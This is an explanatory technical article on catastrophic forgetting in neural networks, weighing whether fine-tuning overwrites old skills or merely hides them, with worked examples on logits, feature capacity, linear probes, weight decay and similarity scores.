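# Overwriting versus overshadowing: whether fine-tuning erases a neural network's old skills or hides them

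## The two hypotheses and what each predicts

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks after a neural network learns new ones. Researchers drew attention to it in the late 1980s, in small experimental networks, and it still affects large language models. Developers first train these models on a very broad collection of text, then fine-tune them by training them further on a smaller, narrower dataset, for example instructions paired with good replies. Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it used to do well, such as mathematical reasoning.

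There are two main hypotheses about what happens to the old skill. Overwriting means that the information or computation behind it is no longer in the network. Overshadowing means that the skill is still there but goes unused because newly learned patterns determine the output. A hidden skill may be easy to recover, perhaps with just a different prompt, whereas the model has to relearn an erased one. Erasure is therefore preferable when a developer fine-tunes a model to stop it doing something harmful. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that suppressing an unwanted behaviour does not guarantee the removal of whatever inside the model supports it.

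This framing of the question comes from a group around Gangwei Jiang at the University of Science and Technology of China. In *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) noted that nobody had settled whether forgetting involves the "overwriting of old modules" or whether new, specialised patterns merely overshadow them. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) concluded that in large language models the function that handles a task "is not overwritten but is instead overshadowed by newly introduced functions".

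### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Each layer contains attention heads and a feedforward block. An attention head combines information from the current token and the ones before it, in proportions that depend on the input, and adds the result to the current token's vector. The feedforward block handles each token separately. Its first matrix detects patterns in the token's vector, and its second adds another vector for each pattern detected.

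The vector for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Because every token shares the same sum, raising one token's logit lowers the probability of all the others, even if their own logits stay the same. Fine-tuning can therefore overshadow an old answer just by raising the score of a new one.

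The numbers in the matrices are the network's weights. They stay fixed while the model answers, whereas hidden states change with each input. Fine-tuning adds an update ΔW to a trained weight matrix W₀, giving W₀ + ΔW. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer numbers by freezing W₀ and learning only a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with r far smaller than d or k. On GPT-3, an r of one or two was enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288.

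LoRA makes it necessary to define "still in the network". The old weights W₀ are all there, and as Hu and colleagues observe, subtracting BA from the combined weights recovers them exactly. But the fine-tuned model computes W₀x + BAx, and the second term can cancel part of the first. If being recoverable by subtraction were enough, LoRA fine-tuning could never overwrite anything, and neither could full fine-tuning if somebody had kept a copy of ΔW. The question of whether fine-tuning overwrites old skills is therefore meaningful only if it is about the combined weights, which the fine-tuned model runs on. This matters for the 2025 verdict because Jiang and colleagues used LoRA for most of their experiments.

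### Doing a task and recognising it

A piece of probability theory makes the dispute more exact. Write x for the input and y for the answer. Suppose that the model first settles, at least implicitly, on what kind of task x calls for, and then carries that task out. The probability of an answer is then a sum over all the tasks that x might call for:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, task) × P(task | x)

The first factor is the ability to do the task, and the second is the ability to recognise which task is being asked for. The formula goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), which used it to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, known as in-context learning. In that explanation, the examples help by raising the probability of the right task. Jiang and colleagues applied the formula to forgetting, with overwriting as damage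 to the first factor and overshadowing as damage to the second.

When a prompt asks for the opposite of "hot", a model might assign a probability of 0.9 to the task "give the opposite" and, given that task, 0.9 to "cold". If no other task leads to "cold", the answer has a probability of 0.81. Fine-tuning on translation into Spanish could then lower this probability in two ways. If the model comes to treat nearly every single-word prompt as a translation request, P(task | x) may fall to 0.1, which lowers the probability of "cold" to 0.09. If it still recognises the task but has lost its knowledge of opposites, P(y | x, task) may fall to 0.1, with the same result. More tests with the same kind of prompt can't distinguish the two cases, because they measure only the product of the two probabilities.

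The formula is limited because its original derivation assumes a model that has fitted its training distribution exactly, and because a real transformer need not keep "which task" and "how to do it" in separate places. The network also learns to recognize tasks, and fine-tuning could overwrite that ability while leaving the skill itself intact. By the definitions above, this still counts as overshadowing if the skill works once something else supplies the task. A finding of overshadowing therefore means that the skill survived, though fine-tuning may have erased the network's ability to recognize when to use it.

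Both kinds of damage can be partial, and both can happen in one model. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found a reversible loss of access to old facts combined with a slow erosion of the facts themselves, and concluded that accuracy measured at a single point in training cannot distinguish the two. Luo and colleagues found a similar sequence in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. After fine-tuning on text that used only some of the grammar's rules, the models soon stopped using the others in their output. Their hidden states continued to represent the dropped rules as equivalent to the kept ones for orders of magnitude more training steps, and only then began to change. Whether such a model has overshadowed or overwritten the dropped rules therefore depends on how far fine-tuning has progressed.

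### An example with three scores

Dividing by task is too coarse for single facts, since the task (recalling a fact) stays the same throughout. The same logic applies to groups of answers, though. Suppose the right old answer has a logit of 5, another old answer has 3, and a new answer, standing for all the answers in the fine-tuning data, has 2. Fine-tuning might raise the new answer's logit by 4 and leave the others unchanged, lower the right answer's logit to 1, or do some of each. The probability of the right answer is the total probability of the old answers multiplied by the right answer's share of that total.

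| | Logits (right old, other old, new) | All old answers | Right answer's share of these | Right answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5, 3, 2 | 96% | 88% | 84% |
| New answers raised by 4 | 5, 3, 6 | 29% | 88% | 26% |
| Right answer lowered to 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 76% | 12% | 9% |
| Some of each | 3.5, 3, 6 | 12% | 62% | 7% |

Ordinary accuracy counts only the top answer, which changes from right to wrong in all three altered cases. Raising the new answers' scores doesn't change the order of the old ones, so restricting the choice to old answers still gives the right one, with the same 88% probability as before. Lowering the right answer's score does change that order, and the same restriction then gives the wrong old answer. In the mixed case, the right answer still ranks first among the old ones, but its lead has shrunk from 2 points to half a point, and a little more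 damage would remove it.

Palit and colleagues describe one way fine-tuning could hide old facts without erasing them. If fine-tuning shifts all hidden states by the same vector, it adds the same bias to the logits for every old fact, favouring the region of the vocabulary that contains the new answers. In their minimal memory model, even when recall was at its lowest, the correct answer for most of the hidden facts still ranked first within its own region.

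If the order among the old answers survives, the information behind it must have survived, because the model could hardly rank the right answers first by accident across many facts. Losing the order is weaker evidence of erasure, which is only one possible explanation. The hidden state may still hold the answer while the readout, the later computation that turns the hidden state into logits, no longer converts it correctly. Logits alone can't rule this out, so researchers also look inside the network.

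### Older forms of the question

Psychologists had drawn much the same distinction for human memory decades earlier. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) distinguished available memories, which are still stored, from accessible ones, which a person can find. They read lists of words, grouped under category names, to 929 high-school students around Toronto. Half the students then recalled the words unaided, while the other half could see the category names. The names helped most on a list of 48 words from 48 categories, where they raised recall by 19.8 words, or 126%. The unaided students therefore still had in memory many of the words they had failed to write down.

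Two features of that experiment carry over to neural networks. Tulving and Pearlstone insisted that conditions stay identical until the moment of recall, since otherwise a difference might reflect what people had stored and not what they could find. By that standard, giving a fixed model a new prompt is a cleaner test than retraining it, which alters what is being tested. They also checked whether the category names merely let students guess. On one list, students given the names wrote down 3.1 more words on average, and guessing could account for only about 0.16 correct words. In tests of forgetting in networks, too, an aid to retrieval may supply the answer instead of helping the network retrieve it.

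Early work on neural networks, by contrast, often described forgetting as erasure. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network 17 sums involving the number 1 until it got them all right, and then taught it 17 sums involving the number 2. According to French (1999), *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% after five more, and to zero by 15 trials. But the early studies judged forgetting by the output alone, and counted an old item as lost once the output had strayed too far from the correct pattern. Like any other test score, this measure can't distinguish an erased skill from a hidden one.

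There was already reason to doubt that forgotten skills were completely erased. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a network on 100 random associations and then on five unrelated ones, which degraded the original hundred. They then retrained it on only 50 of the originals, or only ten. Early in retraining, the associations they had left out improved nearly as much as those they had included. They argued that each association is stored across many connections, so retraining on some associations pushes all the weights back towards their earlier values. Other researchers used the speed of relearning as a measure called savings, after an idea of the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. They often found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could relearn it very quickly, though French adds that later studies found deeper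 forgetting.

The damaged memories that Hinton and Plaut compared to an out-of-focus photograph don't fit either hypothesis neatly. Their mathematical analysis assumed that later learning had added random noise to the weights. In that case, there may be no intact old skill for any prompt to reach, but the weights still keep a trace that speeds up relearning.

The word "overshadowing" has other uses. In animal conditioning, it means that an animal trained with two signals together learns mainly about the stronger one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to false statements that arise when facts common in the training data crowd out rarer ones.

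### Predictions

Overwriting is most plausible when a network has little spare capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about small models trained on very large amounts of data, which may be unable to learn anything new without losing something old. The two hypotheses predict different results in four kinds of experiment.

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's frozen hidden states, to see what they can read from them. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) measures forgetting by the fall in a probe's accuracy on the old task after the network has learned a new one. Overshadowing predicts that the probe stays accurate while the network's own answers fail. This is the pattern that *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) classes as shallow forgetting without deep forgetting.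 Overwriting predicts that the probe fails as well.
- In a relearning test, researchers retrain the network briefly on some of the old material. Overshadowing predicts a fast return that extends to old items outside the retraining set. If overwriting is complete, those other items should improve no more than they would in a network that had never learned them. Blurred weights of the kind Hinton and Plaut studied fall in between.
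- Some interventions change the prompt, a hidden state or part of the weight update without supplying the old answers. One example is adding a function vector, which researchers average from a few attention heads and which makes a model carry out a particular task. Under overshadowing the right intervention should restore the old performance at once. Under overwriting there is nothing for it to restore.
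- Longer training on new data alone can only deepen the damage if the old skill is being overwritten. Overshadowing permits a plateau, and even a recovery in which the old material never reappears, because the pattern that hides the skill may weaken again.

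## A geometric account of how features are lost or misread

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe how lost information and a failing readout would each look in the hidden states. They adopt a common assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, which treats a hidden state as a weighted sum of features:

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

The activation of feature i, f_i(x), measures how strongly a property such as yellowness appears in the input x. The network encodes that property in the direction of the feature vector φ_i, and the vector's length gives the strength of the encoding. Training can rotate, lengthen or shorten the vector.

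A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. A network can encode more than m features by letting the features' vectors overlap, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls superposition. Overlapping features interfere with each other, but this matters little if only a few are active at once.

### Capacity and readout

To measure how much of the space a feature has to itself, Masip and colleagues use its allocated capacity:

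C_i = (φ_i·φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i·φ_j)²

The sum covers every feature, including i itself. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) describes C_i as the fraction of a dimension that goes to feature i. C_i runs from 0 to 1, and the capacities of all the features add up to at most the number of dimensions. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1.

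Later layers have to recover the feature from the hidden state. Masip and colleagues model this with a readout vector r_i, whose dot product with the hidden state, r_i·a(x), should be close to f_i(x). Training can cause forgetting in two ways. The first, which resembles overwriting, is to lower a feature's capacity, either by rotating its vector towards others (overlap) or by shortening it while the vectors it overlaps with keep their length (fading). The second, which resembles overshadowing, is to change the vector without changing the feature's capacity, so that the old readout no longer fits it (readout misalignment).

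A two-dimensional example shows how far these resemblances go. Suppose a layer encodes two features as φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0, 1), and the readout for feature 1 is (1, 0). Each row of the table changes the feature vectors but keeps this old readout. The last column gives the noise variance in the output of a new readout that returns feature 1 with no contribution from feature 2. This variance is relative to the starting point and assumes equal random noise in both dimensions.

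| Feature vectors | Capacity of feature 1 | Output of the old readout | Noise variance with a new readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles | 1 | f₁ | 1 |
| Both rotated by 60° | 1 | 0.5f₁ − 0.87f₂ | 1 |
| 30° apart | 0.57 | f₁ + 0.87f₂ | 4 |
| 30° apart, φ₁ half as long | 0.25 | 0.5f₁ + 0.87f₂ | 16 |
| Parallel | 0.5 | f₁ + f₂ | No such readout exists |

After the 60-degree rotation, the old readout picks up more of the wrong feature than of the right one. The hidden state still contains all the original information, though, so rotating the readout by the same 60 degrees fully corrects the error.

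At 30 degrees apart, the capacity is 1/(1 + cos² 30°), or about 0.57. The features are still separable, because the readout (1, −1.73) is at right angles to φ₂ and returns f₁ exactly, but its squared length is 4, so it quadruples the noise variance. Masip and colleagues therefore go too far in writing that a perfect linear readout requires a capacity of 1 and that later layers can't make up for lost capacity. As Scherlis and colleagues explain, C_i is the squared correlation between a feature and a readout along the feature's own vector, and other readouts can be better.

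A feature with low capacity is therefore damaged but not yet erased. It is completely erased from a layer when its vector has shrunk to zero, so that the hidden state no longer depends on it. If two feature vectors become parallel, the hidden state retains a mixture of the two features that no later computation can separate from that state alone. The capacity formula ranks the last two rows of the table in the wrong order, giving the inseparable pair the higher score. Scherlis and colleagues also give an alternative definition, under which the capacities add up to the number of independent directions in use. Any two non-parallel features in two dimensions then score 1 each.

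When a network has more features than dimensions, no linear readout can remove all the interference, even before fine-tuning. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* relied on nonlinear filtering to deal with it. How well this filtering works depends on which features are active together, which C_i does not account for. Two vectors may overlap heavily without harm if their features never occur in the same input.

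Misalignment also corresponds only loosely to overshadowing. A misread feature is still in the hidden state, but training has broken its link to the output, so part of the old computation is gone even if no new pattern competes with it. If overshadowing comes only from higher logits for new answers, it involves neither of Masip and colleagues' routes, because every old feature and readout still works as before.

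### Which features training changes

To find out when each kind of damage occurs, Masip and colleagues analysed a toy model that takes feature activations as its input. The model encodes them in fewer dimensions as a vector a(x), then applies a readout vector w to predict ŷ = w·a(x). After learning task A, the model trains on task B with a new w, and gradient descent adjusts both w and the feature vectors to reduce half the squared error, ½(ŷ − y)².

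For a single input, the gradient with respect to φ_i is (ŷ − y) f_i w, which is the error times the feature's activation times the readout. Averaging this over the data for task B gives the expected change in the feature vector at each step of size η:

Δφ_i = −η (Σ_j γ_j S_ij − β_i) w

Here γ_j = w·φ_j is the weight the readout gives to feature j, S_ij is the average of f_i f_j and measures how much features i and j occur together, and β_i is the average of y f_i and measures how well feature i predicts the new answers.

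If an old feature never occurs in the new data, then S_ij and β_i are both zero and the vector doesn't change. This is the best case for retention, but it doesn't hold under weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including the weights for features that the new task doesn't use. The worst case is a feature that has conflicting roles in the two tasks, such as one that counted towards a high answer in task A and counts towards a low one in task B. The term in brackets is then large. An intermediate case is a feature that is active in the new data but irrelevant to the new answers, so keeping it readable doesn't improve performance on the new task.

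All of these changes lie along w. With one readout in a 20-dimensional space, a single step leaves the other 19 dimensions unchanged. Each additional readout adds a term along its own direction, so a network with many outputs has fewer directions in which old features are safe from change.

### Tests in small models

Masip and colleagues then trained such a model on five tasks in sequence, with 80 features in 20 dimensions and five readouts per task. Each feature had a 10% chance of being active in any input. As predicted, the model forgot most when all the features were active in every task but each task's answers depended only on its own features. In that case, old features lost capacity through both overlap and fading, and adding readouts made this worse. Giving each task a separate set of active features largely prevented the damage.

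A finer comparison varied how much the tasks agreed about their shared features. When every feature was shared, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 21% if the features kept the same roles, 33% if their roles were opposed, and 36% if the old features were irrelevant to the new task. Irrelevant features were therefore slightly more harmful than opposed ones, although opposed roles were the worst case in the analysis.

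The 21% loss came almost entirely from misreading. Linear probes showed almost no forgetting, but the feature vectors had grown about 44% longer, so readouts fitted to the shorter vectors gave the wrong values. In an intermediate condition, the model's own accuracy fell by 26% and probe accuracy by only 12%. When roles were opposed, however, probe accuracy fell by 16% even though the features had gained both length and capacity. Masip and colleagues suggest that training rearranged the vectors so that the interference between them no longer cancelled out. Higher capacity therefore doesn't guarantee that old information remains easy to recover.

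Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, reached a compatible result with a different toy model, which represented 50 features in as few as five dimensions. Features that were both weakly encoded and heavily overlapped shrank the most, while strongly encoded ones were better preserved despite the overlap. The researchers also trained the model on stored examples of earlier tasks, and they measured the length of feature vectors rather than the accuracy of the model's answers.

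Masip and colleagues found that forgetting got worse when they added linear layers, even though these layers don't let a model compute anything new. When tasks shared features, the old features lost all their capacity in the deeper models. The deeper models also forgot when tasks used separate features, mainly because the vectors grew longer and the old readouts no longer fit them.

The best case fails in a model with two layers. If the first layer encodes feature i as a vector b_i and the second multiplies it by a matrix A, the feature vector is Ab_i. Training on new data that never contains the feature leaves b_i unchanged, but it still changes A and therefore Ab_i. Real networks have many such layers, so their unused features mostly lack the protection described by the formula.

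### Tracking features through a vision transformer

Researchers don't know a real network's features in advance, but they can estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This small network converts a hidden state into a longer list of activations, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state as a sum of learned vectors weighted by those activations. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which extends this method to several models at once. It combines their hidden states for the same input into one shared list of activations, then rebuilds each model's hidden state with a separate set of vectors. Each feature therefore has one vector per model, and comparing these vectors across successive versions of a network shows whether the feature has rotated or faded.

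Masip and colleagues applied a crosscoder to a six-layer vision transformer, which handles patches of an image much as a language model handles tokens. The model learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, as five tasks of two classes each, starting with dogs and trucks, then cats and cars. Each task had its own output head, and training used no weight decay. For each task, the researchers tracked the five features that best predicted the classes and that the head relied on most.

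Accuracy on earlier tasks fell as training went on. The overlap between features stayed largely stable, but their vectors in the last layer shrank, as did their projections onto the old heads. To test for misalignment, Masip and colleagues built new heads from the current feature vectors, weighting each by its original importance. This restored accuracy on the first task, whose features the second task shared, but barely helped with the others. They concluded that fading was the main cause of the lost accuracy.

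The test doesn't establish erasure. A head built by adding up feature vectors doesn't cancel the overlap between them, and the table above shows that a faded feature can still be recoverable, though with more noise. A linear probe trained directly on the hidden states would be a stricter test. Fading alone also can't explain the errors, because shrinking all the features equally would shrink the logits in proportion and, apart from any constant bias, leave the same class with the highest logit. The old features must have shrunk relative to something else that affects the head's output.

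The result also depended on the set-up and the layer. When all ten classes shared a single head, overlap increased and fading was milder. With separate heads, features in earlier layers gained capacity, and a feature for flat ground that had faded from the last layer was important in a middle layer. A feature can therefore vanish from one layer while the network still computes it in another.

Crosscoders penalise long feature vectors, which may exaggerate fading, and different training runs can find different features. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The vision transformer was also small, and Masip and colleagues call the case study preliminary. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) used a different method to study sequentially trained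 vision networks, and found that much of the information that seemed lost was still linearly recoverable, although some concepts did become harder to decode.

If changes to feature vectors cause forgetting, preventing those changes should reduce it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026) stored images from earlier tasks and penalised changes to their hidden states along directions that a sparse autoencoder identified. On CIFAR-100, this raised a pretrained vision transformer's final accuracy from 10% to 51% without retraining on the old labels. Adding that retraining raised it to 76%. But the choice of directions mattered less than the theory might suggest. In a comparison on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of objects, random directions gave 61.1% and the autoencoder's gave 61.4%.

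### How far the account applies to language models

The formula for Δφ_i assumes that the features are known, that training adjusts their vectors directly, and that one linear step maps the hidden state to the answer. None of these assumptions holds in a language model, where many nonlinear layers produce and use each feature. Assigning one direction to each feature is also only an approximation, since some features, such as the days of the week, take up more than one dimension.

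Language models also use the same output matrix for every task. For shared readouts like this, Masip and colleagues' analysis contains an extra term that pushes features active in the new data away from the readouts for old answers. With the usual softmax-based loss, the push against each old answer is proportional to the probability the model still assigns to that answer. The push therefore weakens as the old answers become less probable, so an old feature may survive after the model stops giving its answer.

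Better evidence supports treating features as the units that fine-tuning affects. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open language models, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B, on a series of tasks. Penalising changes to sparse-autoencoder features reduced forgetting. A linear classifier for identifying the units relevant to a task scored 0.87 to 0.88 for sparse-autoencoder features but 0.50 for individual neurons, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is what one would expect if superposition spreads each feature over many neurons.

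Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder with a million features to compare the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning. Only four to five thousand features were specific to each version. Nearly all the shared features pointed in closely matching directions in both versions, but a few thousand had little or even negative correlation, perhaps because the fine-tuned model used an old concept in a new way. These preliminary results suggest that fine-tuning leaves most features in place. But a skill may depend on a few of the features that changed, and comparing one middle layer can't show whether later layers still read the shared features correctly.

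## Evidence from reading old features inside the network

Researchers test whether information about an old task survives new training by comparing how much accuracy a linear probe and the network's own output each lose on that task. They fit a new probe each time, using labelled examples of the old task, so the probe can succeed even where the old readout no longer fits the network's features.

An early study of changes in hidden states seemed to support overwriting. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on two tasks in turn and traced most of the forgetting to the later layers. Freezing the early layers after the first task barely affected accuracy on the second, and resetting the later layers to their old weights restored much of the accuracy on the first. The later layers' activations for images from the first task also came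 to vary along nearly the same directions as those for images from the second. Ramasesh and colleagues called this "erasure" of the first task's subspace.

In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari and colleagues ran probes in one of the same settings. They trained a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five. The network's accuracy on the first five fell from about 85% to 64%, but the accuracy of a probe on its last block fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. Probe accuracy in earlier blocks changed by little more than a percentage point. Most of the information that distinguished the old classes was still readable, even in the last block, where Ramasesh and colleagues had found the greatest change.

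### Shallow and deep forgetting

In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann measure both kinds of loss as a drop in accuracy. Let A_jj be the network's accuracy on task j just after it learns that task, and A_ij its accuracy on task j after it later learns task i. Shallow forgetting is A_jj − A_ij. Deep forgetting is the same difference in the accuracy of a linear probe that is refitted for each measurement.

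The researchers trained a ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. They also trained two networks that had been pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection, a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and a bigger ResNet on photographs of 200 bird species. They split each dataset into a sequence of ten tasks. During later tasks they replayed stored examples from earlier ones, varying the share from none to all.

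Replaying a small store of old data was enough to prevent most deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting fell far more slowly as the store grew, and the gap between the two closed only when the network replayed nearly all the old data. The gap was smaller when each task had its own output head. The pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting, even with very little replay.

How small the store of old data can be depends on the network. In one variant, Lanzillotta and colleagues passed the features through a ten-dimensional layer and replayed 5% of the old data. When all the classes shared one head, shallow forgetting was 52 points and deep forgetting was still 26.

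The researchers attribute the gap to how networks fit small samples. Training pulls the few stored examples of each old class into a tight cluster. Many boundaries separate these clusters perfectly, but most fit the wider spread of the full class badly. The probe does better because the researchers fit it to all the old training data. Much of this shallow forgetting therefore comes from a misaligned readout, not just from new answers outscoring old ones.

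### Weight decay

Lanzillotta and colleagues also analysed what happens to old classes without replay. Late in training on a new task, the gradient changes hidden states only along the directions that separate the new classes. Differences between old classes can survive in the remaining directions, but weight decay slowly shrinks them. With learning rate η, weight decay λ and gradient g, each training step changes a weight w to

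w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

Where the loss gradient is zero, t steps of weight decay multiply a weight by (1 − ηλ)^t, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the average hidden state of an old class shrinks by the same factor.

For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, η was 0.1 and λ was 0.0001, so each step multiplied the signal by 0.99999. Each task had 5,000 images, and 200 passes through them in batches of 64 took about 15,600 steps. After one more task, 86% of the signal would remain, and after nine, about a quarter. These estimates are rough, because the formula describes the late phase of a single task, and every change of task also disturbs the features directly.

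A weaker signal matters only in relation to the noise around it. Lanzillotta and colleagues measure how separable two classes are by the squared distance between their means, divided by their total variance. Part of that variance shrinks along with the old signal, but another part grows with β, the squared length of the current classes' mean vectors (measured from the overall mean). Up to constant factors, separability is

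1 / (β / (1 − ηλ)^(2t) + 1)

Weight decay makes the old classes harder to separate by lowering (1 − ηλ)^(2t), but easier to separate by keeping β from growing too large. Doubling the length of the current classes' mean vectors reduces separability as much as halving the old signal. With any amount of replay, separability stays above zero no matter how long training lasts.

In language models this kind of erosion may be negligible. *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used fine-tuning settings that give an ηλ of 0.00000002. Halving a weight would take about 35 million steps at that rate, and in practice the computer rounded the factor to exactly 1, so the weights didn't shrink at all.

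### Networks that never learned the task

Lanzillotta and colleagues base their analysis on the hypothesis that forgotten classes behave like classes the network has never learned. They found that, soon after a change of task, both kinds of class had only a small component along the directions that separate the current classes. This similarity makes a high probe score ambiguous, because the probe itself learns from labelled examples and, with good general features, may learn the old task whether or not the network ever did.

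Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, tested this possibility by comparing a network trained on a sequence of 19 image-classification tasks with networks that had skipped one of them. Immediately after the task in question, a probe scored 12 to 23 points higher on the network that had learned it. By the end of the sequence, that advantage was between 0 and 2 points, so the network could have learned almost everything the probe could still read by training on the other tasks alone.

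They also proposed dividing the later fall in probe accuracy by the rise during learning of the task. If probe accuracy rises from 70% to 85% during a task and later drops to 71%, the network has lost 93% of what it gained, even though the fall is only 14 points. By this measure, forgetting was about as severe in the hidden states as in the outputs, except for the first few tasks.

These results weaken the case for survival in studies that lack such a comparison, including the one by Davari and colleagues. Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, report that a ResNet's accuracy on its first task fell from 55% to zero, while probes on its early layers reached 67%. They suggest that later training refined the early features. But a probe on the first block had already scored 65% before any forgetting, ten points above the network itself, so the probe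 was evidently learning the task on its own.

The comparison can also suggest that an old skill survived. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tests several methods for removing one class from image classifiers. After four of these methods, the network's own accuracy on that class was zero or nearly zero, but a probe still recovered the class 70% to 83% of the time. On a network retrained without the class, the probe recovered it only 45% of the time. General features can't easily explain a difference of 25 percentage points or more.

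### Probes on language models

Pretrained language models have many general features before fine-tuning begins, so we should expect high probe scores. Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023), in *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, trained BERT, an early transformer, on five text-classification tasks one after another. New probes then averaged 75% to 77% across the tasks, compared with 79% for a model trained on all of them together.

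Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023), in *Learn or Recall?*, found a wider gap between model and probe accuracy when they trained language models to sort requests by what the user wanted. The models' own accuracy fell from about 98% to 10% over 15 tasks, while probe accuracy barely fell after the second task. But transformers that started from random weights also had high probe scores after the same training. Pretraining made a considerable difference only on a harder task, identifying how two things mentioned in a sentence are related.

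Kim and Choi used a similar task with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model that had to write out the name of each relation. They disabled or altered a training method that protects old tasks partway through the sequence. Accuracy on the earlier relations fell by 80 to 82 points, but new probes separated them nearly as well as in the protected model. The protected model's own probe failed on the altered hidden states, so the information remained but in a different form. They concluded that the model had mainly lost access to it.

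But after the whole sequence, a probe scored nearly as well on a model whose hidden layers they had frozen after the first task (75.4%) as on the protected model (77.2%). Most of the probe's accuracy evidently didn't depend on the model having learned the later tasks. Much of what fine-tuning teaches in such cases may be the link between existing features and the right names. A probe can't show whether that link survives, because it learns a new one from the labels.

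One remedy is to fit the probe on some old items and test it on others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) does this with questions that a model is supposed to have forgotten. If the answers are unrelated, a probe that learns some of them can't work out the rest. Luo and colleagues did the same with grammar rules, fitting the probe only on rules that the fine-tuning data had kept and testing it on those it had dropped. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus and colleagues instead got their partial recovery with a linear map from a vision network's new hidden states to its old ones. A simple nonlinear map did no better.

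Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes this distinction. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information was erased, since it may be in another layer or in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

### Similarity scores

Other studies skip the old task's labels and measure how much the hidden states have changed. The usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a set of inputs is arranged in two networks. Let the rows of X and Y be the hidden states for the same inputs before and after training, with the average subtracted. Then

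CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and a change of overall scale, and 0 if they are linearly unrelated.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar the hidden states are before and after fine-tuning, can be low when an old feature survives and high when one is lost. Suppose the hidden states vary along only one direction, which encodes an old feature with a variance of 1. If fine-tuning leaves this feature alone and adds an uncorrelated one at right angles to it, with a variance of 4, CKA drops to 1/√17, or about 0.24, even though the old readout works as well as before. If a network instead starts with two uncorrelated features at right angles and loses one whose variance is 4% of the other's, CKA stays above 0.99.

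Low similarity scores and accurate probes have occurred together. Davari and colleagues' probe reached 80% accuracy on a ResNet whose last block had a CKA of only 0.22. Trivedi and Melwani found that the main directions of variation had turned by an average of 79 degrees, but a new probe still reached 76% of the earlier accuracy.

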